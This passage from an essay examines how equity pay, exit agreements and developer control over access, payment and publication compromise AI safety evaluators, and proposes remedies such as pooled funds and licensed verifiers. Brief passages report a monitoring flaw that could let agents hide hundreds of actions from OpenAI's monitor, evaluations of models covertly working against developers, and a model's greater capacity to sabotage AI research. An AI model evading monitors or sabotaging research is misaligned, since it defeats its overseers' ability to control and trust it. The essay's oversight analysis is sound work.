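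Owning shares also does little to discourage the very worst outcomes. The essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* points out that, in purely financial terms, a company loses no more from destroying the world than from going bankrupt. Likewise, an engineer with $2 million in shares can lose at most $2 million, whether the failure that ruins her employer harms a thousand people or a billion, so any extra caution has to come from her conscience or from a rule.

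### The case for paying risk evaluators in cash

Some people who work on AI safety have proposed that developers pay cash instead of equity to anyone who assesses risks or advises on release. These staff would receive the same total pay, but a fall in the share price would no longer directly cost them money.

One objection is that equity makes a warning more believable. When an employee says a release should stop, and her colleagues know that stopping it will cost her $400,000, they have a reason to take her seriously. They don't have that reason with an evaluator paid in cash, who loses no money by giving the same warning.

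People give a warning less often when it costs them money. Suppose an evaluator with equity speaks up only when she thinks a disaster is at least 60% likely, while one paid in cash speaks up at 30%. The first evaluator's warnings deserve more weight, but the company hears nothing from her about risks between 30% and 60%, which may be the ones that matter for a release decision.

Supporters of paying safety staff in cash also argue that a developer should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, so that staff don't have to lose money to prove they are sincere. This is a good answer in principle, but developers can't foresee every finding, and managers will still have to decide how far to trust the person who reports it. Whether owning shares makes that person more credible also depends on the audience. Colleagues who hold shares may listen more readily to someone who would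 lose money alongside them, whereas outsiders, who often can't tell which statements help a company, have more reason to trust someone with no shares.

Another objection is that separate pay would make evaluators outsiders in their own company. Colleagues might stop telling them things, or treat an unwelcome finding as the work of a rival group. This could well happen, but Moore and colleagues found that people leaned towards the side they worked for even when they were paid a fixed fee, so closeness to colleagues is also a likely source of bias. A developer that keeps its evaluators fully inside the group gets more cooperation but loses some of their independence.

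The largest developers could probably afford to pay evaluators in cash instead of equity, but a start-up with little cash might not. If a developer replaced $1.5 million of yearly equity with cash for each of 200 evaluators, it would spend $300 million a year. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it would spend roughly 0.2% of those reserves each year.

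The harder problem with paying safety staff in cash is that shares can rise in value. Someone who took $2 million in cash instead of Anthropic shares in April 2026 would have missed a gain of $4.4 million by the listing. Few good researchers would accept that risk while other teams kept their shares, unless the developer offered them more cash to compensate. Without that extra cash, the company could end up with less biased but less capable evaluators.

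Paying evaluators in cash also doesn't address the equity held by the people who make the final decision. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the listing price, which puts the founders' total holdings at about $140 billion, or $20 billion each on average. A finding with a 10% chance of cutting the share price by 20% would cost the average founder $400 million in expectation, or $80 million if only the unpledged shares count. At the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" over safety (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The promise may be sincere, but he would still lose money if a safety finding lowered the share price.

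### Shares pledged to charity

According to Canelakes, about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, and the company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer ones. Some employees argue that their equity therefore biases them less, because much of the money will never be theirs.

Pledging shares to charity reduces an employee's private stake, but it can increase what she stands to lose overall if she cares about the charities. Suppose a long-serving employee has $2 million in shares and pledges half. With the match, the charities are due $4 million and she keeps $1 million. A finding that creates a 10% chance of a 20% fall in the share price then costs the charities $80,000 in expectation and her $20,000. If she values a dollar given to the charities as much as one of her own, her expected loss is equivalent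 to $100,000, compared with $40,000 before she pledged.

Employees have a better argument than the one about private wealth, namely that giving up their own shares would remove little of their reason to hope that Anthropic succeeds. Other staff have pledged far more than any one person could, often to similar causes. Canelakes cites an estimate of $23 billion in pledges and $53 billion in matching shares, and an employee who gave up all her own shares would still want the charities to receive that $76 billion. This is a fair reason to doubt that individual sacrifices would achieve much, but anyone who gives it also concedes that the charitable stake is a source of bias and that it affects many employees in the same direction.

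A good cause may even make people more comfortable with making a biased judgement. *Cheating More When the Spoils Are Split* (Wiltermuth, 2011) reports experiments in which people were more willing to cheat when someone else shared the benefit. The participants were not testing AI systems or giving to charity, so the result is only suggestive.

Some staff also say that friends, colleagues and professional status influence them far more than their shares do, and that they don't think about their shares when they argue for costly precautions. Moore and colleagues' results support the claim about social influences better than the claim about not thinking of shares, because the people in their experiment badly underestimated their own bias.

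### Executives' shares and false accounts

The closest measured evidence concerns chief executives, whose reports to investors can raise the price of their own shares. In *CEO Incentives and Earnings Management*, Bergstresser and Philippon (2006) studied accruals, the part of reported profit that has not yet been received or paid in cash. Accruals often depend on judgement, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Companies used accruals more aggressively when the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price. In years with unusually high accruals, chief executives exercised many more stock options, and insiders sold large quantities of shares.

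Burns and Kedia (2006), in *The Impact of Performance-Based Compensation on Misreporting*, studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found that misreporting was more likely when the value of the chief executive's stock options was more sensitive to the share price, but found no significant effect for ordinary shares, restricted stock, or salary and bonus.

Options can reward risk more than shares do. A person with an option to buy a $100 share for $80 gains $50 if the price rises to $150, but loses only $20 if it falls to $50, because she can let the option lapse. Burns and Kedia suggest that this protection makes option holders less afraid that false accounts will be discovered.

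Many AI employees have little protection against a fall in their company's share price. Anthropic's outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.89, according to IBTimes UK, while the shares listed at $83. The price would have to fall by more than 96% before the average option protected its owner from further losses. Until then, the option gains and loses value almost exactly as a share does, and so do restricted stock units. Burns and Kedia's result is therefore weaker evidence of bias at Anthropic than it first seems.

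*Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker, 2010) contradicts both earlier papers. The researchers matched chief executives who had stronger equity incentives with others in similar circumstances who had weaker ones, then compared how often their companies corrected their accounts, were sued over them or faced enforcement action. Companies whose chief executives had stronger incentives did not have more irregularities, and some evidence suggested that they had fewer.

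The method accounts for part of the difference. Fast-growing companies tend to pay in equity, and they may also have complicated accounts that are easier to get wrong. Unless a study compares similar companies, errors caused by growth could look like effects of equity. The studies also measure different outcomes. Optimistic accruals are common and usually legal, whereas a lawsuit or an enforcement action requires someone to notice a serious problem. Equity could encourage small, defensible exaggerations without making executives more likely to commit fraud.

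*The Relation between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues, 2013) helps to reconcile the earlier results by separating an equity package's reward for a higher share price from its reward for a more volatile one. Misreporting was associated mainly with packages that gained value from volatility. Once the researchers accounted for this, the link between misreporting and rewards for a higher share price largely disappeared.

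These studies apply more to Musk or Amodei than to the engineer with the email agent, because a chief executive can influence both the accounts and the share price. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines options granted to ordinary staff, whose position is closer to hers. Companies granted more of these options while misreporting their accounts, and the misreporting companies that granted more were less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

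We would expect this pattern if stock options discourage employees from speaking up. It doesn't prove that they do, because companies that hide problems may also differ from others in other ways, and false accounts can make options look more attractive to staff. But the paper identifies an effect that studies of chief executives would miss. Employees may write honest reports and still hesitate to contradict the company when it publishes something false.

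### Optimists may accept more shares

Equity may also affect who works at a developer. Suppose two equally skilled testers are each offered $400,000 in salary and $1.5 million in equity. One thinks the shares have a 90% chance of keeping their value and a 10% chance of becoming worthless, so she values the package at $1.75 million. The other thinks the two outcomes are equally likely and values it at $1.15 million. The more optimistic tester is more likely to accept.

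*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* extends this reasoning from hiring to promotions and departures. In a reply to the essay, someone who works at OpenAI agreed that selection was "very real", because many people worried about extreme risks refuse to join and others leave under stress. They also thought that many senior staff no longer cared much about money, and that the company rarely fired anyone over such worries. This is one insider's impression, but it suggests that paying staff in cash instead of shares would leave part of the problem in place.

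### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees normally keep their vested equity when they leave a company, but in May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested. The company's documents also allowed it to exclude former staff from share sales, and shares in a private company are hard to turn into money without such a sale.

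A former employee with $2 million of vested equity could lose all of it by refusing to sign, which is 50 times the $40,000 expected cost of a damaging finding in the earlier example. The size of the loss did not depend on whether her criticism affected the share price.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he said the equity he could lose by refusing made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause allowing it to. OpenAI then removed the clause and released most former staff from the promise.

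The agreements are evidence that a developer used equity to discourage criticism from former employees, whether or not its chief executive knew. They restricted what people could say after leaving, so they don't show that safety staff changed test results. There is no way to count how many of the former employees who signed had criticism to make.

### A resignation before vesting

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in 2026 because he was worried about the dangers of AI. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he had been there for four months, and employees' equity didn't start vesting until six. He told the reporter, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios contrasted him with researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with vested shares.

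His resignation is a costly signal of the kind that defenders of equity have in mind. He could have waited two months, received shares, and then said the same things, so it is hard to argue that he spoke to raise Anthropic's share price. He still had a financial interest through his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but a warning about the whole industry could reduce the value of that equity too.

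Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he feared competition would lead it to cut corners later. He did not claim that equity had distorted the company's safety work. His case shows that the prospect of vesting does not keep everyone quiet, but it can't show how many people stay silent, because those who decide to wait for their shares don't make the news.

OpenAI has ended its six-month wait before new employees' equity starts to vest, NDTV Profit reported. A new employee can now leave after a few months without losing all her equity.

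### Could a warning be good for business?

The argument so far assumes that warnings hurt the developer. If they help it, as some critics think they can, equity could bias staff towards exaggerating danger. A company that calls its technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may impress customers and investors. Warnings may also persuade governments to adopt rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

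Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* gives a recent version of this criticism. American developers have warned about powerful Chinese open-weight models, which customers can run and modify themselves, often at lower cost. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, found the timing of calls to slow AI development "very suspicious" because these cheaper models were undercutting American companies, but she also thought the companies had real safety concerns. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also called many views about AI safety "very genuinely held".

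People can sincerely hold a belief that benefits them, so sincerity does not rule out bias. A better test is what developers tell investors. If talk of catastrophe were mainly advertising, Anthropic should have emphasised it when selling $81 billion of shares. After going through the prospectus in detail, thezvi concluded that it played down the danger "quite a lot" and mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly.

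The prospectus contained about 94 pages of risks, including an AI catastrophe so costly that the company could not insure against it (IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). But companies list risks partly because the law requires it and because investors may sue over undisclosed risks, so a long list is poor evidence of a marketing plan.

The critics' case is stronger when a company proposes rules for everyone. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus treats slowing AI development as something the whole industry must do together. A slowdown that binds every company would let the leaders keep their lead, while a company that slowed down alone could lose customers. A company could also hold this position honestly, because a careful company that stops alone may lose the market to careless ones. Both explanations fit the proposal, so we can't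 use it to decide which is right.

Coxon wrote that warnings from people who build AI were "not a marketing stunt", and he had given up shares that a successful stunt would have made more valuable. Academics with no stake in any developer have given similar warnings. The warnings are therefore unlikely to be only advertising, though companies may still choose which warnings to repeat.

How equity biases employees probably depends on what the warning is about. A warning that AI agents will soon be powerful enough to need strict licensing could help a leading developer, while a report that its email agent leaked files in 6% of attacks would reduce its sales. An employee with equity therefore has a reason to overstate the first danger and understate the second. People who test products mostly produce findings of the second kind, so a company's loud warnings about the future of AI are no reason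 to trust its figures for the product it sells today.

### Deferral, recovery and security bonuses

Developers can use shares as well as cash to change what pay rewards. They could make executives keep their shares for several years after a release, so that the executives are more likely to still own them when hidden faults appear. If a fault has a 10% chance of coming to light each year, an executive who sells after one year has a 10% chance of still holding shares when it does, compared with 41% for one who sells after five years.

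Some evidence suggests that the timing of vesting affects what executives tell the public. Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues (2018), in *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*, found that companies released more news whose timing they could choose in months when the chief executive's equity vested. The vesting dates had usually been set years earlier, so the news probably didn't determine them. Longer deferral would not stop companies from timing news this way, but it would make a brief rise in the share price less useful.

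Delaying when equity vests suits executives better than testers. An executive who approves a launch should still have something to lose if it goes wrong. A tester who has to wait longer has more unvested equity at stake each time she reports something her managers don't want to hear.

Companies can also take back past bonuses. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover some incentive pay from executives after correcting a significant accounting error, even if the executives did nothing wrong. Anthropic became subject to this requirement when it listed. But errors in safety claims do not trigger it, and it does not apply to shares that vest only with time.

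*The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions on Earnings Quality and Auditor Behavior* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2012) found that companies corrected their accounts less often after voluntarily adopting rules for recovering executives' bonuses. The companies may have made fewer errors, or their executives may have become less willing to admit errors that would cost them their bonuses. A 2015 follow-up by the same researchers found that, to improve their reported profits, companies relied less on accruals and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending.

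Under a similar rule for AI, executives might have to repay bonuses if their company had left a known failure out of a system card. This would give them a reason to ask for complete results before publication, but also a reason to hide an omission they discovered later, unless those who corrected it promptly could keep their bonuses.

Microsoft has tried to reward security directly. In 2024, a federal review board blamed avoidable errors and a weak security culture for a breach in which hackers linked to China read American officials' email. Microsoft then based a third of the individual-performance part of its senior leaders' bonuses on security, and added security to every employee's performance review. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for that year, and he received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose 63%,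 to $79.1 million, mostly because of share awards.

Microsoft has reported progress on its security plans, but no independent study has shown that the bonuses caused it. In July 2025, attackers broke into many organisations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software. This doesn't prove that the policy failed, since there might have been more attacks without it. The effect of the bonuses also depends on what the company measures. A bonus for having few known faults would reward managers for not looking for them, while a bonus for finding and fixing faults would give managers a reason to employ strict testers and listen to them.

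## Can outside evaluators be independent of the AI companies they assess?

Bonuses for finding faults may make a developer's own testers stricter, but those testers, unlike outside evaluators, still work for the company whose product they test. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let some outside evaluators work inside their companies with access close to an employee's. These embedded evaluators could see how a developer trains a model and which results it leaves out of a system card.

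The evidence on outside evaluators' independence comes from company announcements, contract terms and press reports. It shows where evaluators depend on developers, and in one case evaluators described how that dependence affected their report. Support for the proposed remedies is mostly drawn from other industries and economic reasoning.

### Five kinds of dependence

Suppose an outside evaluator tests the email agent instead of the developer's own engineer. The developer can still influence the result in five ways:

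- It can choose an evaluator with a reputation for leniency.
- It can pay the evaluator and decide whether to hire it again.
- It can limit access, for example by supplying the finished agent but not the records of earlier tests.
- It can insist on approving the report and remove the most damaging evidence.
- It can have other ties to the evaluator, such as a sales partnership, a shared investor or former colleagues on its staff.

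On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes three minimum conditions from the letter: leading AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and it should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings. The letter also asks for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, according to Reuters. By October, more than 200 researchers had signed.

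The condition on payment allows a fixed fee, but evaluators paid this way can still gain from being lenient if strict evaluators lose repeat business, as strict garages did in New York.

### Accenture assesses Anthropic and works with Claude

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) appeared on the same day as the letter. Faculty, the consulting company Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the testing of Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, speak directly to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. It also says there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it.

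Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. It cited the work's urgency, but said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", The Straits Times reported. Urgency is a reasonable defence of starting now, because waiting for a fund that doesn't exist would leave Anthropic's models with less outside scrutiny.

The other business between Anthropic and Accenture is harder to defend. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced that the two companies were forming a business group around Claude and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

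Accenture therefore helps clients adopt the product that its evaluators assess. Suppose this work earns it a profit of $100 million a year, and a damaging evaluation would cut that by a fifth. Accenture would lose $20 million a year even if its evaluation fee stayed the same. The arrangement seems to fail the letter's condition on other commercial business, because a practice with 30,000 trained staff is probably significant.

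Accenture's size could also make it more independent in one respect. A consultancy with many other clients can risk offending one developer more easily than a small evaluator that gets most of its income from that developer. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, the partnership is not exclusive, so Accenture can assess other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

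### METR refuses the fee but still needs access

METR says it refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Anthropic has discussed having METR carry out and fund some embedded evaluation. But critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Such ties could make METR gentler with Anthropic or harsher with its rivals. METR and an evaluator without these ties could test for this by assessing the same records from several developers. Personal ties are hard to avoid because the field is small, and many of the people who can assess an advanced model have worked with someone who built one.

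Evaluators who refuse payment still depend on the company for access. When researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, the initial plan gave them two days at OpenAI, but they spent six days there over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

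The researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and OpenAI redacted some non-public information. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement while drafting, editing and redacting.

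This is direct evidence that an AI evaluator can feel pressure without taking a fee. METR and Redwood still published an embarrassing report, and they may have been right to consider future access, since a harsher report could have left the public with fewer investigations. But readers can't tell how much the pressure changed the report's wording. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

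### Who decides what an evaluator may publish?

OpenAI's earlier contracts required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing their research. The clause, reproduced in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), also treated whatever an evaluator produced by using an unreleased model as confidential. If OpenAI never released the model, the evaluator would always need its permission to publish the finding. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it listed several that evaluators had published after such a review.

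In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". In October, however, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, that both companies had sought strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. One person said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

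Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

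A developer has good reason to check a new evaluator's first report for misunderstandings, but it could do that by commenting on a draft. A right of approval also lets it block a correct report. If Anthropic applies its rule for new evaluators to Faculty, Anthropic will choose the evaluator, pay it, control its access and approve its reports.

An earlier review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents shows why evaluators need the right to disclose redactions. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive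 information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. The review improved OpenAI's security even though little of it was published. It was much less useful to outsiders, who could not compare the summary with the 61 pages it was based on. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

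### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni said he had also helped investigate the attack.

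Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

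OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that their conduct went beyond working with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping its promise to embed outside evaluators.

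OpenAI has not published enough detail about the alleged violations to settle the dispute. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi is sceptical of the company's account but accepts that OpenAI could have legal and ethical reasons for keeping details private.

The dismissals may make other employees more cautious, whichever account is right. An engineer may fear losing both her job and her unvested equity if she speaks frankly to an evaluator. The three researchers urged OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would let employees judge which conversations are safe, if they trusted the company to follow them.

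### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. It will publish two reports.
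- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It will set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two agreeing on its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
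- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

The four firms assessing OpenAI will see much more than they could by questioning a finished model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs. But OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

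OpenAI also retains a lot of control over the work. In many cases it can approve each member of an evaluator's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine has a conflict of interest too, because its parent company is suing OpenAI. An AI safety researcher says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators will have access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem able to talk to employees.

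Apollo's terms cover what happens if an employee tells it something important. Suppose an engineer wants to mention that her team tested the email agent on harder attacks and left the results out of the system card:

1. If she contacts Apollo and is not on OpenAI's list of approved staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation.
2. Apollo can't publish what she says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from test records.
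3. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.
4. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redaction affects its conclusions.

These terms improve on the summer review because readers can learn that something is missing. Requiring confirmation also protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake. But the engineer may have to identify herself to OpenAI before she has told Apollo anything, and after the dismissals she might keep quiet. If she never made a statement, Apollo could not report that OpenAI had refused to confirm it.

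OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list.

| Kind of dependence | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which can often approve individual team members too |
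| Who pays | Anthropic | METR takes no money from AI companies | OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer all assessors payment that did not depend on results |
| Who grants access | Anthropic, which promises access like an employee's but has not settled the details | OpenAI, for one training run at first | OpenAI, for selected models, records and staff |
| Who approves publication | Anthropic reserves approval over reports from new evaluators | OpenAI can redact confidential information | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Transluce can't report on internal-only models |
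| Other ties | Accenture uses Claude and helps clients adopt it | Critics cite ties to Anthropic's investors and staff | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion |

Goodfire reportedly declined to sell to OpenAI, which is some evidence of its independence. But the possibility of a sale can influence an evaluator long before one happens, and a rule against AI companies owning evaluators would not cover that influence.

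Evaluators that work closely with developers do publish unwelcome findings. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was more capable of sabotaging AI research than earlier models. It also discloses that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators have some leverage if they can publicly decline to give an assessment, because readers will ask why they declined.

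### A pooled fund that assigns evaluators

In a pooled fund, developers would pay a third party, which would choose each developer's evaluator, pay that evaluator a fixed fee and set the minimum access it must be given. Another evaluator would then recheck part of the work. A similar set of measures, which also assigned auditors at random, cut false pollution reports in Gujarat by about 80%.

A shortage of evaluators may be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of money. Anthropic plans to invest at least $200 million a year. If five developers each put that much into a fund, it could pay 1,000 evaluators $1 million a year each, which is probably far more evaluators than it could find.

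The comparison with Gujarat is limited because an inspector can sample a chimney without much help from the factory's owner, while an AI evaluator needs the developer to provide access to models, records and staff. Even a developer that can't choose its evaluator can send incomplete transcripts or allow interviews only with loyal employees. The fund would therefore need the power to publish any refusal of access and to withhold its verdict.

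Large contributors could still bias the results. If payments were voluntary and one developer supplied 40% of the budget, it could influence the fund's managers by threatening to leave. A compulsory levy would remove that threat but give the government more influence, and ministers may want their own country's developers to look safe. Individual evaluators might also be lenient with a company where they hope to work later.

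### Assurance levels with conflict rules

An audit could mean two days with a finished model or a year inside the company. Under the proposed AI Assurance Levels, readers could tell how thorough an audit was. The levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even against deception.

The scale would also need conflict-of-interest rules, because even a thorough auditor can be biased. An evaluator could first declare its owners, clients and donors, and any shares its employees hold. An independent reviewer would check the declaration against fixed limits before the evaluation began. The final report would include the level of assurance, the evaluator's remaining ties and anything the developer had refused to provide.

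Limits on how much of an evaluator's income can come from the company it assesses are hard to set, because a percentage cap favors large firms. Accenture earns tens of billions of dollars a year, so under a 5% cap it could receive $200 million a year from Anthropic and easily pass. A small non-profit that got 10% of its budget from Anthropic would fail, even if it had no other business with the company. A better rule would also cover the evaluator's other dealings with the developer and the share of income that the unit doing the evaluation gets from the developer.

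The developer could still bias the result by hiring the most lenient evaluator that meets the rules. Whoever awards the levels could also face pressure to be generous, much as rating agencies did. And a developer could pay for an AAL-1 audit and advertise it as "independent", knowing that few customers would ask about the level.

### Licensed verifiers

Legislators in California (SB 813) and Illinois (SB 315) have considered giving outside verifiers a role in state law. Under the version of SB 813 that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, California's attorney general would examine private organisations' methods and independence from the industry before designating them to certify AI systems. A developer could then seek certification from one of them and, if the certified system later injured someone, use the certificate as a defence in court.

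A licence can keep out incompetent verifiers and those that a developer owns. The attorney general could also withdraw the designation of a verifier that lost its independence. But developers would still have a reason to look for the most lenient licensed verifier, and the legal protection that comes with a certificate strengthens that reason. If a certificate cut a developer's expected legal costs from $100 million to $20 million, it would be worth $80 million to the developer, many times the cost of the assessment.

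The verifier has to weigh the extra business from a lenient verdict against the risk of losing its licence. Suppose leniency would bring in an extra $2 million, and the licence is worth $50 million in future profits. Leniency is then profitable if the chance of losing the licence is below 4%. The chance would probably be lower than that under a state office that rarely re-examines certificates, and officials without technical staff may have to rely on the verifier's own account.

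A state could instead require audits of all large developers without offering any protection in court. This would prevent developers from avoiding scrutiny and make a favourable report less valuable to them. They would still prefer lenient auditors, so the state might also have to assign the auditors.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

When a developer buys liability insurance, the insurer chooses an inspector, sets the premium and pays for any damage the policy covers, so an overly optimistic assessment can cost the insurer money. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American insurer, has inspected the boilers it insures since the nineteenth century.

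Suppose a policy covers up to $500 million, and the true chance of a claim for the full amount is 2% a year. The insurer should expect to pay out $10 million a year. If its inspector puts the chance at 0.5% and the insurer charges $2.5 million a year, it loses an average of $7.5 million a year. The insurer therefore has a reason to hire a strict inspector. After an accident, it also has a reason to search for results the developer hid, because finding them might let it refuse the claim.

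However, these losses may take a long time to appear. If the chance of a claim is 2% each year, there is an 82% chance of no claim in ten years (0.98^10). An employee paid a bonus for each policy she sells could underestimate the risk throughout that time and leave before anyone notices. Competing insurers could also relax their inspections to win customers.

The policy's limit also caps the insurer's financial interest in preventing accidents, because one that does $500 billion of damage costs this insurer no more than one that does $500 million. Insurance is therefore better suited to failures such as leaked invoices than to the catastrophe that Anthropic's prospectus describes as too costly to insure. An insurer also has little reason to publish an inspection that its competitors could use for free.

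| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays the evaluator | Who could still bias the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | The fund, with developers' money | Large contributors, politicians, and developers that restrict access |
| Assurance levels with conflict rules | Usually the developer, among evaluators that meet the rules | Usually the developer | The developer through its choice, and whoever awards the levels |
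| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from the state's list | The developer | Verifiers competing for clients, and officials under political pressure |
| Liability insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | Staff paid to sell policies, and developers that hide faults |

A government could combine these designs, for example by having a fund assign licensed verifiers and publish the assurance level of each report. It would still have to decide who settles disputes over redactions.

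### Too few evaluators and too many secrets

Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, and two reviewed OpenAI's monitoring. The first group had so much material that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An evaluator whose agents ran on the assessed company's own model would depend on that company in another way.

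Independence rules would make the shortage worse. Five developers, each with an embedded team of six, would need 30 evaluators. If evaluators served for one year and then had to wait a year before joining a rival developer's team, the total would rise to about 60. Strict rules on past employment and shareholdings would exclude many people with the right skills, because the developers trained them.

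The best argument for accepting arrangements like Accenture's for a while is that they build capacity. Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend at least $2 billion between them on this, and an evaluator with a conflict of interest may still find faults that nobody else would have looked for. The risk is that the expertise grows mainly inside firms that do other business with developers, leaving a future fund with few independent evaluators to assign.

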